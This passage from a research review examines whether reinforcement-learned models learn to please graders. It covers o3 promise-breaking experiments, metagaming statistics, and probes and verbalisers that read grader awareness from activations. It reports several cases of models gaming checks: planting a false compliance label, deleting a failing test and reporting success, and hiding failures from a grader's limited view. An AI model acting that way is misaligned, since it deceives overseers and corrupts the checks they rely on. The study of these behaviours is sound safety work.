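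The coding-style results give some evidence against the second explanation. If only the leadership's influence had declined, it should also have lost influence relative to users and EU law, but there was little sign of this. However, all three could have lost influence together, leaving the gaps between them unchanged. The honesty experiment compared only the grader and the leadership, so the same check isn't possible there.

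After extra training to believe that the grader rewards completion, the late checkpoint broke promises about as often as before, while training it to believe the opposite lowered the rate to 9%. One interpretation is that the model already behaved as though graders rewarded completion, and the documents about honesty changed that.

### Did the models remember both preferences?

The contrast can rule out belief transfer only if the model takes both preferences into account. When asked directly, the o3 checkpoints nearly always correctly identified the grader's preference and usually identified the other authority's. But in their written reasoning during the tasks, they sometimes mentioned the grader's preference and almost never mentioned the other authority's.

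This is a serious weakness because a model that remembers that graders like single quotation marks, but forgets that the leadership prefers double ones, might assume that the leadership wants single ones too. It would then be like a model with only one belief. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint uses single quotation marks after recalling only the grader's preference. In another, it recalls both preferences and breaks its promise anyway, which is better evidence that it sides with the grader. But the researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common each case is.

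The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents' contents more often, so the gap might have grown because of better recall. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only responses that correctly recalled at least one authority's preference and got none wrong. The grader gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% in each comparison. But on the ten task sets they had added for o3, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses. The filter also kept responses that mentioned only the grader, so the analysis doesn't rule out belief transfer.

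Poor recall can be a sign of whom a model has learned to please. The copy of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership correctly stated EU law's preference only 27% of the time when its training documents gave the two conflicting preferences. After training on the EU documents alone, it was right every time. A closer look at its answers about EU law found that 18% recalled both preferences correctly but then gave the leadership's. The documents had taught it the EU preference, but its learned tendency to please the leadership affected even its answers to factual questions.

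Another possibility is that graders are more closely associated with code than users or executives are, so improving a model's coding also makes graders more salient to it. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing the grader with PEP 8, Python's official style guide, but haven't done so. They did check whether longer reasoning, garbled responses or the use of log-odds explained the trend, and found that none did.

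Each copy generally had only one training run. Five repeats of one setting, using an earlier recipe, gave rates within six points of each other, a small spread compared with a gap of 78 points. The repeats shared more than four-fifths of their documents, so completely new documents might have produced more variation. The rise over training is more uncertain because it comes from a single run of a single model family.

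### Stating the preferences in the prompt

Højmark and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the experiment that stated both preferences in the prompt. Both o3 checkpoints again sided with the grader, but the gap didn't consistently grow during training. When the preferences were in the user's message, the gap rose from 56 to 69 points against users but fell from 50 to 48 against OpenAI's leadership. When they were in the system's or developer's instructions, the gap was larger at the early checkpoint than at the late one.

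The researchers think the prompt-based version fails because later checkpoints are more likely to recognise the stated conflict as a test. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would reduce any effect of a preference stated in the prompt. Training on documents avoids the recognition problem because the prompt contains no conflict.

But the researchers distrust the prompt-based version partly because it didn't show the increase they expected. If that expectation helps decide which measure to trust, the trusted measure's results can't then be used to confirm it. The tests on models with known preferences don't settle which measure is better, because the prompt-based version passed a similar test when the researchers told models whom to please. Redwood's models provide more independent support for the document method. They are evidence that it responds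 to a difference in training, although the prompt-based version may have done so too.

### A grader's verdict and a person's mind

In these experiments, the grader was a program that scores code. The documents stated what it rewarded, so a model could act on them without representing what information the grader had or treated as true. A positive gap is therefore evidence of verdict prediction. A test of perspective modelling, like the one with panels K and M, would have to leave the verdict for the model to infer.

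The alternatives to the grader's preferences were those of users and OpenAI's leadership. The results suggest that reinforcement learning made o3 more sensitive to a scoring program's preferences relative to these people's. They don't suggest that o3 became better at representing a human rater, and none of the documents described one. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from limited evidence, which these experiments didn't require.

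The same limit applies to Marks and colleagues' model. It learned from documents which features reward models score highly, and it could exploit this without representing why a rater would like chocolate in a recipe.

### What models write about scoring

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and researchers can read it for mentions of graders. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study that did this for the same stretch of o3's training. The share of responses in which the model remarked that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. The training included no alignment tests.

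The study also counted a broader category, metagaming, which it defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight "outside of the narrative of the scenario". This includes speculation about how a task is scored or whether anyone will review the work, even if the speculation is wrong. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. In one environment, the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there.

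Over the same period, the model didn't become significantly better at telling real conversations from evaluations when researchers asked it to. This suggests that training had made it more inclined to think about evaluation but not more able to detect it. OpenAI reports that metagaming also increased during more recent training runs.

A model can think about its grader and then ignore it, so metagaming isn't the same as reward-seeking. In one environment, OpenAI found that reasoning about oversight and reward increased during training while the rate of misaligned actions ended about where it had started. Such reasoning is often long and inconclusive, so it's hard to tell what led to the final action. This is one reason Højmark and colleagues measured changes in behaviour.

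Critics of the definition of metagaming argue that a model receives only text, has to work out who wrote it and why, and can't know where the experimenter thinks the scenario ends. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. The late checkpoint answered 4. This looks like reward-seeking, but a model could also treat the block as a second, conflicting instruction. The objection is weaker when a model speculates about hidden tests that the prompt never mentions.

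Another criticism is that many of the faults people see in everyday use look more like reflexes than attempts to win approval. For example, a model may keep exaggerating its success after a user says they dislike it. A model that wanted the user's approval, and could adapt its behaviour to get it, would stop, so the exaggeration is what this report calls a fixed convention.

Both accounts can be true of one model, since it could adapt to its grader on short coding tasks and still follow fixed habits in conversation. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may show on some kinds of input and not others. They measured it mostly on short coding tasks, where reinforcement learning is intense and there are many signs of a grader.

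It is also unclear how much of this behaviour remains after safety training. The 87% rate of promise-breaking comes from a checkpoint that OpenAI never released. OpenAI's study compared metagaming in the late checkpoint with metagaming in the released version of o3.

| Alignment test | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task that can't be completed | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions on which a high score has a cost for the model | 23.5% | 54.5% |
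| Pressure to falsify a report | 54.9% | 2.7% |

Metagaming was rare in actual use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent.

In the test with the falsified report, misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Safety training may have taught the model to be honest for the intended reasons, or to stop writing down its thoughts about scoring. OpenAI said it couldn't yet tell which. Reading the model's reasoning can't settle the question, because Højmark and colleagues note that Anthropic has found signs of grader awareness in a model's internal activity when its written reasoning didn't mention grading.

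## What has been found inside trained models

Anthropic found these signs in the model's activations, the lists of numbers a network computes at each layer for every token it reads or writes. If a model represents its grader, some pattern in those numbers should change when it infers that a grader is present. Researchers look for such patterns with probes, steering and trained verbalisers.

### Probes and steering

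A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. A quick way to build one is to run the model on two prompts that differ in one idea and subtract the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two releases of one model with different safeguards, describes probes of this kind. One prompt was "The Assistant is writing code:", and the other added that the assistant was in a training episode and would be graded. The probe is the direction

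v = h(graded prompt) − h(plain prompt)

where h is the activation at the prompt's last token. To score a token in some other text, the researchers take its activation a, subtract the average activation ā, and calculate

score = cos(a − ā, v)

The cosine is 1 when the activation and the direction point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. A high cosine means that the activation resembles those produced by text about grading, but not that the model uses this information when it writes. The direction also reflects everything else that differs between the two prompts, such as the mention of training.

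Steering tests whether the model uses the information. While the model writes, the researchers add some of the direction to its activations or take some away:

a → a − α · v

If steering a model along a direction changes its output, something along that direction may have been affecting the output. But pushing a network in almost any direction can disrupt it, so Anthropic also steers with irrelevant directions for comparison, such as the difference between a sentence about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

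Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an experiment that subtracted directions related to being tested, with the strength α set to a tenth of the average activation size. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately. It also rose, though by less, when the researchers subtracted meaningless directions as a control, and every direction they tried made the output measurably worse. Only the increase beyond the controls is evidence about awareness of testing, and the loss of quality makes even that hard to interpret.

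### Putting activations into words

A probe can find only what a researcher thought to look for. A verbaliser writes a description of an activation without being told what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser V, receives a single activation and writes a short text z. The second, the reconstructor R, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the average error small:

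L = E[ ‖a − R(z)‖² ], with z drawn from V(a)

The trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variation in activations, so the descriptions carry a lot of information.

This loss does not require a description to be true. When the text was about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check, unlike a claim that the model suspects it is being graded.

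The researchers therefore tested the method indirectly, on a model's awareness of being tested. Their verbaliser produced more descriptions of testing for evaluation transcripts than for transcripts of real use, and fewer when the researchers rewrote the evaluations to look realistic. It flagged only 2 of 50 real coding sessions, and in both, people were discussing how to design evaluations.

So the descriptions track something connected with testing. But the verbaliser is itself a language model that can recognise a coding test. An activation might encode only "short task with hidden tests", and the verbaliser could add that someone is grading it.

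### A false label and a deleted test

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) contains the first of the company's findings about graders that year. It describes two training transcripts in which the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned grading but the model's text never did.

In one case, the task prohibited macros. The model used them anyway and put an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of its script. The verbaliser described those tokens as a marker "to signal to potential checkers" and a trick to hide the script's intent from automatic checks.

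In the other, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted the file containing that test, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Around a tenth of the tokens produced descriptions involving a grader, including one about being penalised for deleting tests. These descriptions are less surprising given that the prompt specified that most of the model's reward would come from passing the tests.

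Anthropic calls the phenomenon rare and didn't test whether the grader-related activity affected the model's behaviour. The false label could be a convention, if statements of compliance had earned reward on earlier tasks. The word "trick" suggests more than a convention, but the verbaliser might produce that word from an activation that encodes only a mismatch between the label and the code.

The researchers also searched with sparse autoencoders. They found a feature for knowingly breaking rules, which became active as the model deleted the file, but no feature for grading. They suspect their autoencoders were too small to learn one.

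### Fifty tokens from each episode

Two striking transcripts don't show how common this is. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across the reinforcement learning of Opus 4.8, which it released in May. It took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each episode, used a verbaliser to describe the activations at those tokens, and had a Claude model judge whether each description involved reasoning about a grader or a marking scheme.

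In around 5% of episodes, the judge found such reasoning even though neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned grading. A second judge looked for exploitative cases, in which the model adapts its behaviour to game the grader instead of doing what the task intends, and found them in 0.5% of all episodes. The 0.5% includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, so it is not a subset of the 5%.

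The 5% is more fragile than it looks. Suppose that one flagged token is enough to flag an episode, and that the pipeline wrongly flags one token in 1,000. It would then flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of episodes even if no model ever represented a grader. For the similar judge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for awareness of testing, two of the researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with it on 97%. That is good accuracy for a single description, but it can't rule out one false alarm in 1,000.

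Sampling can also miss real cases. If a model represented its grader on 1% of the tokens in an episode, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it about 60% of the time. Anthropic thinks the 5% figure could be an underestimate and says it doesn't trust the pipeline to give precise rates.

A forum post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, points out that most of the evaluators in the card come from the same family of models as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This is particularly relevant here because this kind of verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, and another Claude model judges its descriptions. If Claude models tend to see graders where there are none, the verbaliser and the judge could both make that error.

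### Noticing a grader and playing to it

In June, the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 distinguished nominal grader awareness, which means registering that a grader exists, from exploitative grader awareness, which means considering how the grader will interpret an action. Anthropic ran this analysis on a version of the model that differed from the released one in ways that could change the results. The findings also may not carry over to the newer models Anthropic has released, including Claude Fable 5.1.

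The researchers first sorted their coding environments by the risk that a model would learn to exploit a grader that was itself a model. Most of the awareness they found was nominal. Both nominal and exploitative awareness were more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness appeared almost nowhere else.

This time the probes provided a partial check on the verbaliser. Within the high-risk environments, transcripts the verbaliser flagged scored higher on the probes than those it didn't. That makes it less likely that both tools were only reacting to the general look of training tasks. But both used activations from the same 50 tokens, so they could share some errors. Sparse autoencoders again failed to find grader awareness. Tools that look for awareness of testing also agree only weakly. For Mythos 5, Anthropic found substantial discrepancies between probes, verbalisers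 and the model's own answers.

In the high-risk environments, grader awareness rose during training, and the nominal kind rose more. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also recorded a rise, but flagged far fewer episodes.

The researchers then steered against grader awareness by subtracting the grading directions, and measured three habits in how the model presented its code. Without steering, the model often described minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, and declared that it had followed the user's instructions. It did all three less often with steering. The part of the reward that came from judging the model's behaviour also fell, and it fell most with the most specific of the three directions. The researchers had the impression that the solutions themselves changed little, but they didn't measure this.

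So something along those directions helped produce habits that the graders rewarded, though it is still unclear what. The earlier cards had reported only that the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned graders.

One of the directions came from a prompt about "using a style that explicitly exploits an LLM judge". Subtracting it could remove a representation of ingratiating style as well as one of a judge, which could explain why the researchers measured less ingratiating style. The sentences about trains don't control for this. A better control would compare plain code with code in a showy style, without mentioning a judge.

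Even if the direction does represent being graded, it might act only as a cue. The model could have learned to announce its compliance whenever it detects a grader, without representing what that grader likes. This would be a convention like adding comments for beginners, except that the cue is inside the network. To show that the model predicts the grader's verdict, researchers would need to change its representation of what the grader rewards and find that the habit changes to match.

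Anthropic also found that grader awareness couldn't fully explain the habits. It rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, with more natural user messages and parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the training prompts must also have been triggering the habits.

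The verbaliser detected little grader awareness in real use inside the company. A model that presents its work one way when it registers a grader may therefore present it differently to users, even though the developer's reward was meant to shape what users see. The loss is small in this case, since few people would mind losing a coding assistant's remarks about its own good conduct. Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour when it suppressed grader awareness, but it didn't test whether strengthening that awareness makes the model cheat more.

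Penalising high probe scores to remove grader awareness could instead teach a model to represent its grader in a form that the probe misses, and the probe would stop being useful. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that its probes had revealed, but never used probe scores directly as a training signal.

### Changing what the model expects to be rewarded

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to testing verdict prediction with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. They used the odd-number puzzle, in which a block of text in the prompt rewards even answers. Adding the block changed the model's answers from always odd to almost always even, and the model never mentioned the reward.

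The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned that even numbers were rewarded, and they were especially clear at the last character of the block. The researchers edited a description by replacing "reward" with "penalty" and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results gave them a steering direction:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They averaged this over five descriptions and added the average to the model's activations at that single character. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction instead, and it still answered with numbers every time.

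The edit changed the model's representation of what would be rewarded, and the answers changed accordingly. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked simply by priming the model with them. Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence of verdict prediction inside a trained model.

It is also a toy example. The prompt stated the reward rule, so the model didn't have to infer what its grader would reward. The model may also have read the block as a second instruction, in which case the edit would have reversed that instruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the model's behaviour on this prompt is brittle.

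### Did feedback training put the grader there?

Pretraining may already have supplied a representation of grading. The increase during Mythos 5's training suggests that training made the representation more active in some environments. It doesn't show that training created the representation, or that rewards for particular answers strengthened it.

The increase might not even reflect a change in how the model represents graders, because the researchers sampled tokens from text that each snapshot wrote, and later snapshots write different text. If later snapshots more often remark that they have followed instructions, the verbaliser may associate those remarks with graders. Running every snapshot on the same transcripts would remove this problem. Including the model from before any feedback would show how much was already there after pretraining.

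### What models represent about their users

There is clearer evidence that models represent the people who write to them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they could use their verbalisers to identify traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the conversation contained clues.

In one case, a model seems to have formed a badly mistaken representation of its user. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In a conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the verbaliser's descriptions repeatedly suggested, long before the reply, that the user's first language was Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers found the same pattern in five conversations with replies in five different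 languages. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply early on and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

This led them to the cause, which was that some messages in the fine-tuning data had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. To predict those answers, a model had to guess which language the user had written in. The data never stated the user's first language, but guessing it reduced the training loss, so the model learned to guess.

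Preference training gives a model less reason to do this for hired raters, because the prompt usually contains no clues about them. A model can learn what raters like on average, but it has little basis for guessing what a particular rater knows.

Representations of users can also differ from what a model writes about them. In a Mythos 5 transcript, a writer sent furious, profane messages about drafting errors. In its written reasoning, the model accepted the criticisms as fair, but the verbaliser described the user as manipulative and abusive, words that appeared nowhere in the conversation. In a related example from the monitoring of Opus 4.8, a feature labelled "not legitimate" became active when the model gave up a correct claim because a user objected. That suggests the model hadn't simply been persuaded, though representing its own answer as improper is different from representing what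 the user believes.

### The rater's beliefs

Neither the three system cards nor Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a representation of a rater's beliefs that drives a feedback-trained model's answers, but the researchers weren't looking for one. Anthropic's judges searched for signs of a grader or a marking scheme, and its probes contrasted being graded with not being graded. The graders were mostly programs and other models.

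Some of the verbaliser's descriptions hint that the model represented what the checker could detect. A false No_macro_used label can mislead a checker only if the checker reads the label and doesn't notice the macros, so a model that added the label to mislead the checker would have represented what the checker could detect. But this interpretation depends on the details of a few descriptions, and details are the least reliable part of a verbaliser's output. No steering experiment supports it.

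The best example of a model considering what a grader can see comes from the model's written reasoning. Anthropic reports that, during internal use, Opus 4.8 was working in software that showed an AI grader the last 400 kilobytes of the session and prompted the model to continue if tests were still failing. The model opened the script that did this and decided that the grader was wrong to reject its work. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough successful output that earlier failures would fall outside the 400 kilobytes the grader saw.

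That plan makes sense only if the model represents what the grader can and can't see, so it counts as perspective modelling in that session. Anthropic describes attempts to get round AI graders as very rare. The model had also just read how the grader worked, so the example doesn't show that feedback training taught it anything about graders.

Steering could test for beliefs more directly, with prompts like these:

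- The reviewer left, and then an edit broke the program.
- An edit broke the program, and then the reviewer left.

The two contain almost the same words, but the reviewer could have seen the program break only in the second. An experimenter could subtract one activation from the other, steer with the difference while the model writes its report to the reviewer, and check whether the model becomes more or less likely to mention the fault. Repeating the experiment with a passer-by in place of the reviewer would show whether the effect depends on who will judge the work.
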